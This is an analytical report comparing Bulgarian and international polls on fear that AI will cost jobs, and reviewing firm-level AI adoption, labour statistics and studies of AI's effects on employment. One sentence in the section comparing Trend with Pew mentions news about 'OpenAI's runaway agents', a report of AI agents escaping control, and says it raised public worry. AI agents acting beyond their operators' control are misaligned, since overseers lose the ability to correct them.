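Three other Bulgarian polls fall between Trend's two surveys, and only one of them has a published result on jobs.

The earliest is hard to date from the Bulgarian coverage. BNR's *Gallup*, a short undated news item, reports that 38% of Bulgarians saw more problems in AI and 21% more opportunities, while a third said they didn't have enough information to judge. The item also describes a regional pattern, with Europe and North America gloomier than India, Africa and the Middle East. The same pattern appears in Gallup International's *Most People like their Jobs, Satisfaction with the Remuneration is still Lacking*, a release on a survey of 45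 countries. The release dates the Bulgarian interviews to 7–14 November 2023, so the poll very probably came only five months after Trend's first survey. (Gallup International has no connection with the American company Gallup, Inc.)

Myara asked about jobs in a telephone poll in March 2025. According to BNT News, 54.2% said AI was more likely to lead to job losses, 21.1% saw it as an opportunity for relief, presumably from some of their work, and 20.1% said they didn't know enough about the issue. BTA's *Myara Agency Poll* (2025) has the milder wording that AI "may result in job losses", which would be much easier to accept. The BNT News version is more believable, because respondents seem to have been choosing which of two descriptions fitted AI better.

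Alpha Research's July 2025 question was about AI's effect on humanity as a whole, not on jobs. According to BTA, those who expected AI to benefit humanity by speeding up progress in science, medicine and other fields were mostly graduates and people aged 18 to 39, the groups that used AI most. Those who saw a threat were more often older or less educated people who didn't use it.

| Poll | Interviews | Sample and method | Question, as the press reported it | Main answers |
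|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Trend survey | 10–16 June 2023 | 1,008 adults, face to face | What will AI do to jobs? | 45% job losses, 4% new jobs |
| Gallup International | 7–14 November 2023 | 806 adults, face to face | Will AI bring the world more opportunities or more problems? | 38% problems, 21% opportunities |
| Myara | 14–18 March 2025 | 801 adults, telephone | Is AI more likely to mean job losses or relief? | 54.2% job losses, 21.1% relief |
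| Alpha Research | 7–14 July 2025 | 1,000 adults, face to face | Will AI benefit humanity or threaten it? | 36% benefit, 32% threat |
| Trend survey | 12–18 October 2026 | 1,002 adults, face to face | Does AI threaten employment in the next five years? | 42% yes, mainly certain occupations; 33% yes, a large share of jobs |

The three results on jobs come from different questions with different answer options, so the rise from 45% to 54% to 75% does not establish a trend.

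Polls on AI in general show how misleading it can be to compare answers to different questions. Gallup International found 1.8 pessimists for every optimist in November 2023. In March 2025 Myara asked how people felt about the development of AI and found 2.3 concerned people for every enthusiastic one. In July 2025 Alpha Research found 0.9 pessimists for every optimist. In October 2026 Trend found 1.4 people who expected mainly risks for every one who expected mainly benefits. The sharp drop between March and July 2025 is more likely due to the wording than to a change in mood, since Myara's "concern" is much milder than Alpha Research's "threat to humanity".

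These ratios are also no evidence that Bulgarians have become gloomier about AI overall since 2023. Fear for jobs could still have grown, because people can come to like a technology and still expect it to put others out of work. But if that fear had jumped by 30 points, opinions of AI as a whole would probably have worsened somewhat too.

### Could the difference between 45% and 75% be chance?

No. Both surveys have a sampling error, so the margin for the difference between them has to combine the two:

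margin for a difference = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For 2023, 0.45 × 0.55 divided by 1,008 is 0.000246. For 2026, 0.75 × 0.25 divided by 1,002 is 0.000187. The square root of their sum is 0.0208, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.041, or about four percentage points. Sampling error alone would put the difference between 26 and 34 points. Clustered interviews would widen the margin to perhaps five points, which is still much smaller than the 30-point difference.

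The 2023 and 2026 surveys measured different things, so whether fear has grown depends on which 2026 result is compared with the 45% from 2023. In 2026, 75% saw at least some threat to jobs, which is 30 points higher. But 44% named job losses as a concern, which is about the same, and 33% saw a serious threat to a large share of jobs, which is 12 points lower.

None of the three is a proper match. In 2023, respondents could tell Trend that AI would lead to job losses or that it would create jobs, so those who chose job losses were probably thinking of its overall effect. The equivalent group in 2026 is everyone who expects fewer jobs in total. That group plausibly includes the 33% and an unknown part of the 42% who saw a threat mainly to certain occupations. If fewer than three in ten of the 42% expect fewer jobs in total, there has been no rise since 2023. If half of them do, the comparable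 figure for 2026 is 54%, a rise of nine points.

### How much of the rise is real?

There are good reasons to think that some of the increase is real. The same company interviewed people of the same ages in the same way both times, so differences between pollsters don't apply. The 2026 question also set a limit of five years, while none of the reports on the 2023 survey mentions one. A time limit should lower the result, because someone who expects AI to destroy jobs only in the 2040s can truthfully say no.

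Pollsters who have repeated a question outside Bulgaria have mostly found more worry. In Quinnipiac's American polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points in the year to March 2026. In Ipsos' *Gen AI goes mainstream*, 52% of people around the world said that products using AI make them nervous, 13 points more than in December 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which brings together surveys from more than 30 countries, also describes nervousness as growing. Worry has probably grown in Bulgaria too.

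Bulgarians also know far more about AI than they did. The share using generative AI has doubled since NSI's 2025 survey, and many people who had no opinion in 2023 must have formed one since. Wider use could have raised fear for jobs, but it could also have lowered it. Users were more hopeful than non-users in Alpha Research's survey, and BTA reported that the company expected attitudes to improve as more people tried AI.

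One reason to think wording produced much of the rise is that the 2026 question had two kinds of "yes", which Trend's 75% adds together. A survey in Romania by RoCoach and Novel Research suggests how large the effect could be. Dumitrescu, in *Most Romanians optimistic about AI but third fear for their jobs*, reported that 35.7% expected AI to lead mainly to job losses, while 42% expected a balanced outcome in which certain jobs disappear but the loss is offset. Most people in the second group could truthfully have told Trend that AI threatens certain occupations. Counting both groups would raise the Romanian figure from 35.7% to 78%.

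Something similar could have happened in Bulgaria. A respondent who thought in 2023 that AI would destroy some jobs and create others may well have chosen a neutral answer. In 2026, that respondent would probably count towards the 75% without having changed their opinion.

The 2023 answers about personal worry also suggest that the 45% may understate how many Bulgarians already saw some threat to jobs. That year, 37% worried about their own field, which made personal worry four fifths as common as general worry. In British and American polls, it was only about half as common. At that ratio, 37% is about the level of personal worry one would expect if 75% saw a threat to jobs, which would mean that little has changed. This comparison is tentative, though, because the 2023 question may have exaggerated personal worry. It is easier to say that AI could replace people somewhere in one's field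 than that it will take one's own job.

Many of the opinions are also loosely held. When Myara asked how people felt about the development of AI, 37% said they weren't familiar with the issue, but on the jobs question only about 25% said they weren't informed enough or couldn't decide. So at least 12% of the sample said they weren't familiar with AI and then gave a view of what it means for jobs, and opinions like that can easily change with the answer options.

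Very similar questions can give very different results. In May 2023 Gallup asked 5,458 American adults online whether AI would increase the number of jobs over the next ten years, decrease it or have no effect, and 75% said it would decrease. Less than two years later Quinnipiac put a similar three-way question to Americans by telephone, and 56% expected fewer job opportunities. Read as a trend, the two polls would show fear for jobs falling by 19 points while ChatGPT and similar tools were spreading through American offices, which few people would believe. A 30-point rise across two less similar questions deserves at least as much suspicion.

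A real increase of around 10 to 15 points seems most likely. Quinnipiac and Ipsos found roughly that when they repeated their questions, and it is not far from the nine-point rise that results if half of Trend's milder group expects fewer jobs overall. This estimate is a judgement, and the true change could be close to zero or above 20 points. Dnes.bg's headline is probably right about the direction, but the published 2026 results don't establish it.

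### Which question would settle it?

Trend could find out by repeating its 2023 question with the same wording and answer options. According to press accounts, the question was roughly whether AI will lead to job losses or create new jobs, though only Trend's own text would give the exact wording. If half of the next sample got this question and the other half got the job-threat question, Trend could also measure the effect of the newer wording. With about 500 people answering the old question, a change of more than about five points from the 45% recorded in 2023 would be unlikely to be due to chance.

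Repeating the 2023 question about people's own field of work would be just as useful. The 37% result already provides a baseline for personal worry, and respondents know more about their own field than about the whole labour market.

International surveys can't yet show whether fear for jobs has grown in Bulgaria since 2023. Lau and Nugroho (2026) write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data exist on how people think about AI. Gallup is now asking about awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll. If Bulgaria is among them, as it was in 2025, later rounds could track Bulgarian opinion with the same questions, but only from 2026 onwards.

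## Are Bulgarians more worried than people in other countries?

Bulgarians are probably about as worried about AI and jobs as other Europeans, although this comparison relies on answers to different questions and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Trend's results are hard to compare with those of the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, because the two asked different questions. In spring 2026 Pew asked people in 37 countries what AI would do to the total number of jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. Trend's 75% would place Bulgaria third, but it includes the 42% who saw a threat mainly to certain occupations.

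### What do surveys of many countries show?

Ranking countries by how worried people are requires a survey that asks the same question in each one, and Pew's is the best recent one on jobs. Lippert and colleagues (2026) published the results on 17 September in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. Pew and its local partners interviewed more than 42,000 people between early February and mid-May, according to *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444.

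Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the US over the next 20 years. They could also say they weren't sure. Pew varied whether "more" or "fewer" came first, so that neither answer gained from its position. Its question is more balanced than Trend's.

TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reported that people who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more in 34 of the 37 countries. The median shares across the countries were 46% for fewer jobs, 9% for more and 25% for not sure.

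Some of the national figures in the table come from *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ*, an article on the Russian news site APN (2026). APN is not a strong source, but its figures match TechSpot's wherever the two overlap.

| Country | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% |
| Australia | 76% |
| United States | 71% |
| Greece | 68% |
| Canada | 61% |
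| Britain | 61% |
| France | 60% |
| Hungary | 50% |
| Median of 37 countries | 46% |
| Nigeria | 26% |

TechSpot gives no figure for Bulgaria. APN's list appears to be in descending order and stop at France, so any other European country in the survey was probably below 60%. Greece, Britain and France are therefore likely to be more worried than most of Europe, and Hungary is a better guide to the typical European country.

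Euronews' *Fear of AI job losses now outweighs hope of new jobs* (2026) appeared two days after Pew's report and almost certainly describes the same study. The "now" in its headline misleadingly suggests that hope used to outweigh fear. Pew had previously asked the question only in the United States, where 64% already expected fewer jobs in August 2024 and 5% expected more.

Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, covers every member state, including Bulgaria. The interviews for its *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) took place in April and May 2024. Across the EU, 66% feared that robots and AI would cause job losses, according to Euronews (2025). That figure is probably the share who agreed that more jobs will disappear than new ones will appear because of robots and AI, a statement on Eurobarometer's factsheet for Austria.

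The 66% is an EU average. The share of Bulgarians who agreed with that statement would be the most direct test of whether they differed from other Europeans in 2024. That figure would still be more than two years older than the Trend survey, and some respondents may agree with a statement whatever it says.

Euronews also reported that the EU share had fallen from 72% "five years ago", but the factsheet compares its results with 2017, so the interval was more likely seven years. Either way, the earlier interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and respondents probably took "robots and AI" to mean machines in factories.

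Many Europeans who expect job losses still view AI at work positively. Eurobarometer found that 62% viewed robots and AI at work positively, so if both results cover all respondents, at least 28% did so while also expecting job losses. Trend found the same mix of views in Bulgaria. The positive share ranged from 48% to 86% across EU member states, so the EU average may not reflect a typical country.

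Bulgaria is missing from the country charts in Stanford's AI Index. The Index's chapter on public opinion relies heavily on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, carried out in March and April 2025. Ipsos asked people how likely AI was to replace their current job within five years. Stanford HAI reports that 11% said very likely, about a quarter said somewhat likely and 56% said not likely. Just over a third therefore thought it at least somewhat likely, close to the 37% of Bulgarians who told Trend in 2023 that they worried about their own field.

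The AI Index's ranking of countries on job creation is best ignored. The text lists South Korea and Nigeria among the countries where more than 60% expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, but the chart beside it shows answers to a different question, whether AI policy should prioritize scientific progress or protective regulation. The ranking also conflicts with Pew's, in which South Korea is tied for most pessimistic. Different wording could explain some of the conflict, but an editing mistake seems more likely.

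### How does Bulgaria compare with Czechia and Romania?

The Czech survey is the more useful of the two because its respondents came from a random sample. CVVM, the polling centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences, surveyed 1,031 people aged 15 and over between 27 March and 8 April 2026. According to *Umělá inteligence (AI)* (Katrňáková and Marek, 2026), the centre picked municipalities at random, then six addresses in each, then one household per building and one person per household. All but 23 respondents answered online, but nobody could join the panel by clicking on an advertisement. Some bias towards internet users probably remains, since people who dislike computers are more likely to refuse.

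Among Czechs, 36% agreed that AI will cause mass unemployment and 51% disagreed. Only 7% agreed strongly. The closest Bulgarian figure is the 33% who told Trend that AI seriously threatens a large share of jobs. With two samples of about 1,000, chance alone could produce a four-point difference, so these results are effectively the same. The questions differ, however. "Mass unemployment" is a stronger phrase, which should lower the Czech figure, but Trend also offered a milder "yes", which must have lowered the Bulgarian figure by drawing some people away from the "seriously threatens" answer.

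When CVVM asked Czechs who had heard of AI to describe in their own words the risks it poses to humanity, 16% mentioned job losses, compared with 44% in Trend's survey. Job losses ranked first in Trend's survey but fourth in the Czech one, behind weaker thinking and dependence on AI (30%), disinformation (23%) and loss of control over AI (17%). The shares for false information and loss of control were close in the two surveys.

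Bulgarians may really be more preoccupied with jobs than Czechs are, but Trend gave people a list of concerns and CVVM didn't, and a list reminds people of concerns they would not have thought of themselves. The leading Czech answer, that AI makes people lazy and worse at thinking, is also not among the four concerns reported from Trend's survey, perhaps because Trend didn't offer it.

Czechs use AI more often than Bulgarians, but about the same share never use it. Among Czechs, 41% use it at least several times a week, compared with 33% in the Trend survey, and 27% never use it, compared with 28%. CVVM's better-known figures are that 72% of Czechs use AI at least sometimes and 51% use it at least weekly.

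The Romanian numbers are much higher and much harder to believe. *Survey: More than 8 in 10 Romanians use AI* (Marica, 2026) reports that 83% of adults said they used AI in a poll of 2,000 that the polling company AtlasIntel conducted for the Edge Institute between 17 and 21 June 2026. Nearly 77% of the users, or about 64% of all respondents, used it at least weekly. A year earlier, official statistics had put young Romanians behind young Bulgarians in AI use.

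AtlasIntel usually recruits people while they are browsing the web. If it did so here, the sample left out Romanians who are rarely or never online, and the respondents were probably more interested in technology than most. Their use of AI is also roughly what one would expect from keen internet users. Only 15.4% used it at work, about the same as in Bulgaria's official statistics, but 77.9% used it privately, compared with 44% of Bulgarians.

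Marica's article covers who uses AI and for what, so it can't be used to compare fear for jobs. The survey by RoCoach and Novel Research provides a better Romanian figure: 35.7% expected mainly job losses. That is again close to Trend's 33%, although the Romanian respondents could also choose a balanced outcome.

### Is Bulgaria above or below the European average?

Bulgarians' level of worry is most likely near the European average, and is more likely to be slightly below it than far above it. In Bulgaria, Czechia and Romania, roughly a third of people accept a strong claim about job losses. The questions differ a lot, so the similarity is partly luck, but if Bulgarians were exceptionally worried, these results would probably show some sign of it.

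Pew's question is harder to compare with Trend's, because nobody knows how many of the 42% in Trend's milder group expect fewer jobs overall. If two in five of them do, 50% of Bulgarians expect fewer jobs, the same as in Hungary. The Bulgarian share would match France's 60% if nearly two thirds of the milder group did, and Greece's 68% if five in six did. A result close to Hungary's seems most plausible, since people who pick "mainly certain occupations" have passed over a more sweeping answer.

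The two surveys also differ in timing. Pew asked about the next 20 years and Trend about the next five, which should make Trend's figure lower. But Pew finished interviewing in May, which Horváth points out was before the news about OpenAI's runaway agents, after which worry about AI became much more prominent in public debate. Trend interviewed in October, when that news was still fresh. Most of the alarm was about danger to humanity rather than jobs, so it may not have affected answers about job threats much, but it is unlikely to have made people less worried.

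Bulgarians don't seem unusually gloomy about AI as a whole either. In Trend's survey, 32% expected mainly risks. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the median share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% across 37 countries, and about half said so in Greece in 2025. Expecting risks is different from feeling concerned, so the five-point gap with the median means little, but the wider gap with Greece is harder to dismiss.

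### Does using AI make people less worried?

Within a country, people who use AI tend to fear it less. In the Czech survey, 30% of those who used it at least weekly agreed that it will cause mass unemployment, compared with 41% of everyone else. With about 500 people in each group, chance could account for around six of those 11 points, so the difference is very probably real. It doesn't show that using AI reassures people, because frequent users are also younger and better educated, and someone who expects AI to ruin the country may not want to use it.

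American experts show a similar pattern. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in the AI Index, 39% of people who work on AI expected it to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. These experts know the technology far better than most people, but their careers also depend on it.

The relationship seems to reverse between countries. The American company Gallup also surveyed 37 countries, separately from Pew. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern overall but that worry was high in Western countries. According to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

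Both patterns can be true. Rich countries have more AI users, but they also differ from poor ones in many other ways, including what people do for a living and what they read about AI. Hearing about AI may also affect people differently from using it, since news about AI often covers layoffs, while people mostly use ChatGPT for help with things like emails. TechSpot reported that in Pew's survey, people who were more aware of AI were more likely to worry about jobs.

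Some of the difference between countries comes from how many people have an opinion. TechSpot notes that in many middle-income countries, people with less money and education were less likely to expect job losses largely because more of them were unsure. Leaving out everyone who gave no view raises the share expecting fewer jobs from 50% to 68% in Hungary and from 71% to 83% in the United States, which shrinks the gap between them from 21 points to about 14.

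A University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries found that more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, and that trust in AI was also high there. This is limited evidence that familiarity with AI increases trust, because the survey was online and, according to Stanford HAI, its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Across whole populations, however, AI use rises with national income.

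Bulgaria's low AI use by EU standards is a poor basis for predicting worry, because the pattern among Czech users suggests more fear and the pattern across Gallup's countries suggests less.

### Does a weak labour market make people more worried?

Pew's results give little sign that people worry more about AI where work is already scarce. South Korea, Australia and the United States had the largest shares of people expecting fewer jobs, and none of them has had especially high unemployment in recent years. Nigerians, who have far fewer secure jobs, were almost evenly split, with 27% expecting more jobs and 26% expecting fewer.

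Greece fits better, since it has had some of the highest unemployment in the EU for well over a decade. But Greeks were also among the most concerned about AI in general in Pew's 2025 survey, so their view of the labour market may be part of a broader distrust.

The kind of work people do probably matters more than how hard it is to find. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* uses Pew's 2025 data to show a striking relationship between income and pessimism about AI. Rich countries have more of the office jobs that chatbots can help with or take over, and TechSpot suggests this is why people there expect more job losses. GZERO Media (2026), reporting on another international poll, says fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs are especially acute in advanced economies.

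South Korea is a good reason to take this explanation seriously. In 2025 only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the lowest share in Pew's survey, but a year later 76% expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Dislike of AI can't explain that expectation. It seems to reflect confidence that the technology will work, and South Korea has many jobs that AI could do.

A proper test would compare unemployment, occupations and income across all 37 countries, because it is easy to pick four or five that support almost any theory. Still, both versions of the labour-market explanation predict less worry among Bulgarians than among the French or the British. Unemployment in Bulgaria has been low in recent years, and a smaller share of its workers have the office jobs most exposed to AI.

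## Is AI costing Bulgarians their jobs?

AI is probably costing some Bulgarians their jobs, but by mid-2026 the number was too small to stand out in the national statistics. Unemployment was 3.5%, and more than four in five firms with ten or more employees did not use AI. Any losses so far are most likely in outsourced customer service and junior software work, where national averages would hardly show them.

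### How many firms use AI?

In 2026, 17.2% of non-financial firms with ten or more employees used AI, according to the NSI results in News.bg. NSI's *ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises* (2025) gives 8.5% for the year before, and BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI* gives a Eurostat figure of 3.6% for 2023. Use has grown almost fivefold in three years, and about half of today's users started in the past year.

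Large firms are much more likely to use AI. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 42.7% use it, compared with 24.3% of medium-sized firms and 15.2% of those with fewer than 50. The gap between industries is even wider, from 7.4% in construction to 66.2% in telecommunications, programming and information services. Because large firms also employ more people each, the share of employees whose employer uses AI must be well above 17.2%, the share of firms that use it.

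A firm counts as a user if it has any AI technology, such as a chatbot that drafts advertisements or a camera that spots faulty parts. Yordan Ginev, who chairs AIBEST, the association of Bulgaria's outsourcing and technology companies, applies a stricter standard. In Investor.bg's *Само 8% от компаниите у нас са внедрили истински изкуствен интелект*, he put the share of companies that have truly adopted AI at 8%. He gave that figure in October, before NSI's new results, and it is suspiciously close to the old official one. The official count can also miss some use. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry points out that people are taking up these tools faster than organisations formally adopt them, and an accountant who quietly pastes emails into ChatGPT may not appear in the employer's answer.

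AI's effect on jobs depends more on what firms do with it than on how many have it. The most common technology is software that analyses written text, used by 11.6% of all firms, followed by tools that generate images, video or sound (10.9%). AI automates workflows or supports decisions at 7.5% of firms and generates text, speech or code at 6.6%. Among the firms that use AI, 36.9% apply it to administration and management and 34.8% to marketing and sales.

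Of the ways firms use AI, automating workflows comes closest to replacing people. About 44% of AI-using firms did it in both 2025 and 2026, so it has spread about as fast as AI use in general. Fewer than 4% of all firms used AI this way in 2025, and still only one in thirteen did in 2026.

Firms in Germany, Finland and Latvia use AI more widely than Bulgarian firms, according to figures their statistical offices published in November. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that more than a third of German firms use AI, and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) gives a share of 55 per cent for Finland. Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports that use is growing among Latvian firms.

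| Firms using AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 38% | 55% |
| Germany | 26% | 37% |
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% |
| Bulgaria | 8.5% | 17.2% |

Bulgaria has nearly caught up with Latvia in companies' use of AI. Small firms are almost level, at 15.2% in Bulgaria and 15.3% in Latvia, but Bulgaria's large firms are well behind, at 42.7% against 62.9%. If AI in companies destroys jobs on a large scale, the losses should appear in Finland well before they appear in Bulgaria.

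### What do the labour statistics show?

Unemployment rose from 3.2% in the first quarter of 2026 to 3.5%, or 107,100 people, in the second, according to NSI figures in Mediapool.bg's *Безработицата се покачи до 3.5% през второто тримесечие* (2026). These figures imply that roughly 9,000 more people were unemployed, in a labour force of about 3.06 million, of whom about 2.95 million have work.

Unemployment in Bulgaria normally falls in spring, when hotels and building sites hire, so a rise at that time of year is notable. Investor.bg's *Безработицата в България се повишава до 3,5% през второто тримесечие* reported that youth and long-term unemployment rose as well. One would expect youth unemployment to rise if AI were doing the work of beginners, but also if employers were nervous, because the cheapest way to save on staff is to stop hiring, which affects people who don't yet have a job.

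Men make up 61% of the unemployed, while the office and clerical jobs that AI can do best employ mostly women. This is only weak evidence against AI as the cause of unemployment, because AI could also replace software developers, who are mostly men.

Other employment figures look good. Publics.bg's *Заетостта в Европейския съюз се повишава леко през второто тримесечие* (2026) reports Eurostat's second-quarter employment rate for people aged 20 to 64 as 76.8% in Bulgaria and 76.4% in the EU. The Bulgarian rate was 0.1 percentage points lower than in the first quarter. In September the labour-market commentator Svilen Kolev told Investor.bg that employment was at a record high. In October 13,085 unemployed people started jobs through the state labour offices, according to Cross.bg's *Над 13 000 безработни са с нова работа през октомври* (2026).

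The unemployment rate leaves out people who lose a job to software and then stop looking for work or move abroad. Mediapool.bg argued in September that Bulgaria has a reserve of people outside the labour market whom the rate misses. Eurostat's broader measure also counts people who need work, or more of it, but aren't classed as unemployed. It stood at 5% in Bulgaria in the second quarter, up from 4.8% in the first but less than half the EU's 11%. So there may well be a reserve, but there is little sign that a growing number of people want jobs and can't get them.

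### Is the real problem a shortage of workers?

The Institute for Market Economics, a free-market think tank in Sofia, thinks Bulgaria has too little AI. Slavova's *Изкуствен интелект, но реален недостиг на умения* (2026), which the institute published on the day of NSI's new results, argues that firms find it ever harder to recruit yet make little use of the technology that could make up for missing staff. A lack of skills is one of the main reasons they don't use it more. Only 28.1% of firms use software to manage their resources, and only 10.5% use business analysis software.

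Demographic data support the first half of this. For every three Bulgarians approaching retirement, only about two young people are reaching working age. Because the workforce shrinks every year, a machine may take over a job that nobody would have filled.

The vacancy figures fit less well with a desperate shortage of workers, which should leave many posts empty. Eurostat put Bulgaria's vacancy rate, the share of all posts that are empty, below 1% in 2025, among the lowest in the EU. Perhaps many small firms never advertise, or have given up. Employers who complain of a shortage may also partly mean that they can't find workers at the wages they offer.

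The claim about skills rests on a small group of firms. NSI asks about obstacles only when a firm has considered AI but not adopted it. In 2025, such firms made up 5.6% of non-users, and 72.7% of them cited a lack of expertise. The other 94% of non-users had not considered AI, so a shortage of specialists could have stopped them only if it kept them from considering it.

Even a real labour shortage does not protect everyone. Welders can be scarce in Plovdiv while call-centre agents lose their jobs in Sofia, and few of the agents will become welders. The 42% of Trend's respondents who saw a threat mainly to certain occupations may have had roughly this situation in mind.

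### Which Bulgarian jobs are most at risk?

The workers most obviously at risk are the people in Sofia and other cities who answer calls and emails for foreign companies, and the programmers who write routine code for them. They work on a screen, usually in a major language, for clients who chose Bulgaria largely because it was cheap, and AI competes directly on price. Ginev, who heads the outsourcing industry's association, advises Bulgaria to bet on high technology, where he says AI can hardly replace experts. That sounds like an admission that AI can replace some other workers.

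The Swedish payments company Klarna is an example of how such jobs might disappear. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna bought most of its customer service from outside contractors, so the contractors lost the work and Klarna did not have to dismiss those agents itself. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting human agents again. A Bulgarian contractor could lose a client in the same way without anyone in Bulgaria announcing layoffs because of AI.

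Hiring freezes are even harder to see. Suppose a call centre of 1,000 people loses 30% of its staff every year, which is not unusual in that business. If it stops replacing them, it will have 700 employees after a year without having dismissed anyone.

There is no official count of Bulgarian jobs lost to AI, since labour statistics record who is out of work but not whether AI was the cause. Counts based on company announcements can be misleading, because investors react better to job cuts attributed to AI than to cuts attributed to falling sales. The American firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that US employers blamed on AI, under 5% of all the cuts they announced that year.

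Bulgarian employers mostly talk about opportunity. Kasparyan and Nedeva (2025), in *Изкуственият интелект*, an analysis for the Bulgarian Industrial Association, conclude that AI makes workers more productive and improves the quality of their work. They name a lack of top specialists among the main obstacles and want a national strategy on AI and employment to show how each sector should adapt, which suggests the change will not be painless. The unions put more weight on control. Both large Bulgarian confederations, CITUB and Podkrepa, belong to the European Trade Union Confederation, which has called for an EU directive on algorithms at work that would keep a human in charge of decisions about staff.

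President Iliana Yotova told a new alliance of businesses and scientists for sustainable AI on 3 September 2026 that AI would affect a large part of the classic professions and that workers would need retraining. She also said Bulgaria should study which occupations are most at risk so that it is not caught unprepared. Cross.bg's *Йотова с предупреждение за изкуствения интелект* (2026) states in its headline that many professions "are threatened", a stronger claim than any it attributes to Yotova.

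### What does it mean for a job to be exposed?

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The example below uses invented but plausible hours for a customer-service agent who works 40 hours a week.

| Task | Hours a week | Could AI do it or speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering routine questions | 16 | Yes |
| Looking up orders and rules | 6 | Yes |
| Writing up calls | 6 | Yes |
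| Settling disputes and calming angry customers | 8 | Hardly |
| Training and meetings | 4 | Hardly |

The first three tasks take 28 of the 40 hours, so the job's exposure, weighted by time, is 70%. If AI halves the time these tasks take, the same work needs 26 hours instead of 40, so 70% exposure does not mean that 70% of agents will lose their jobs.

The same exposure of 70% can affect jobs differently, depending on the employer and its customers. If the number of calls stays the same, a team of 100 could shrink to 65. If lower prices bring in enough contracts to increase the work by about 54% (100 divided by 65), the team could stay at 100. The company could also keep everyone and have them spend the saved hours on the disputes, which would change the job and give customers better service.

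Measured time savings have been smaller than in this example. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour, so each problem took about 13% less time. Newer and less skilled agents gained most. But the company introduced the tool in 2020 and 2021, and assistants have improved greatly since, so 13% is a poor guide to how much time an assistant could save now.

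One of the most careful estimates for whole countries comes from Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025). They asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks, had experts correct the scores, and then used an AI model to extend them to the tasks of every occupation in the international classification. They estimated that about 25% of workers worldwide, and 34% in high-income countries, were in occupations with at least some exposure to AI.

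The World Bank moved Bulgaria into the high-income group only in 2024, so a reasonable guess lies between the two figures, or about 740,000 to a million workers. As a rough check, NSI found that in 2025 only 44.8% of people working in firms with ten or more employees had internet access for their work, and in construction only 28.9% used it. Most had jobs where a chatbot would have been of little direct use, which fits an exposure of a quarter to a third of workers better than one of half.

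Few of these people are in the most exposed group, where AI could do most of a worker's tasks. That group is 3.3% of workers worldwide, and the same share of Bulgarian workers would be about 100,000 people. The share is higher in rich countries, and about twice as high among women (4.7%) as among men (2.4%). The ILO's researchers expect most exposed jobs to change rather than disappear. They were judging the AI of early 2025, though, and each improvement increases the number of tasks AI can do.

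### What have studies abroad found?

The best-known evidence of jobs lost to AI comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. They compared jobs with high and low exposure to AI within the same firms, so that one company's bad year would not distort the result. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Among software developers of that age, it fell by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

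By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no effect on pay or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT appeared, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 1%. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support and software development, and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. AI users reported saving only around 3% of their working time.

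A third group, Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, studied the whole American labour market in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing and, in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, saw no disruption that stood out from earlier periods such as the spread of the internet.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish study mainly follows people who already had jobs, while the American losses are mostly among people whom firms never hired. A fall in employment among under-25s in a few occupations would also barely move a national average. If 120,000 Bulgarians aged 22 to 25 have jobs (a guess) and a fifth of those jobs are in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall would eliminate about 3,000 jobs. That would add a tenth of a percentage point to the unemployment rate,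 too little to notice in NSI's quarterly releases.

Whether AI caused the American decline is still disputed. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both would hurt young programmers. The payroll study found much the same pattern after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, which is good evidence against the overhiring explanation and partial evidence against the interest rate one. AI probably did reduce hiring of young Americans in exposed jobs, though perhaps by less than 13%.

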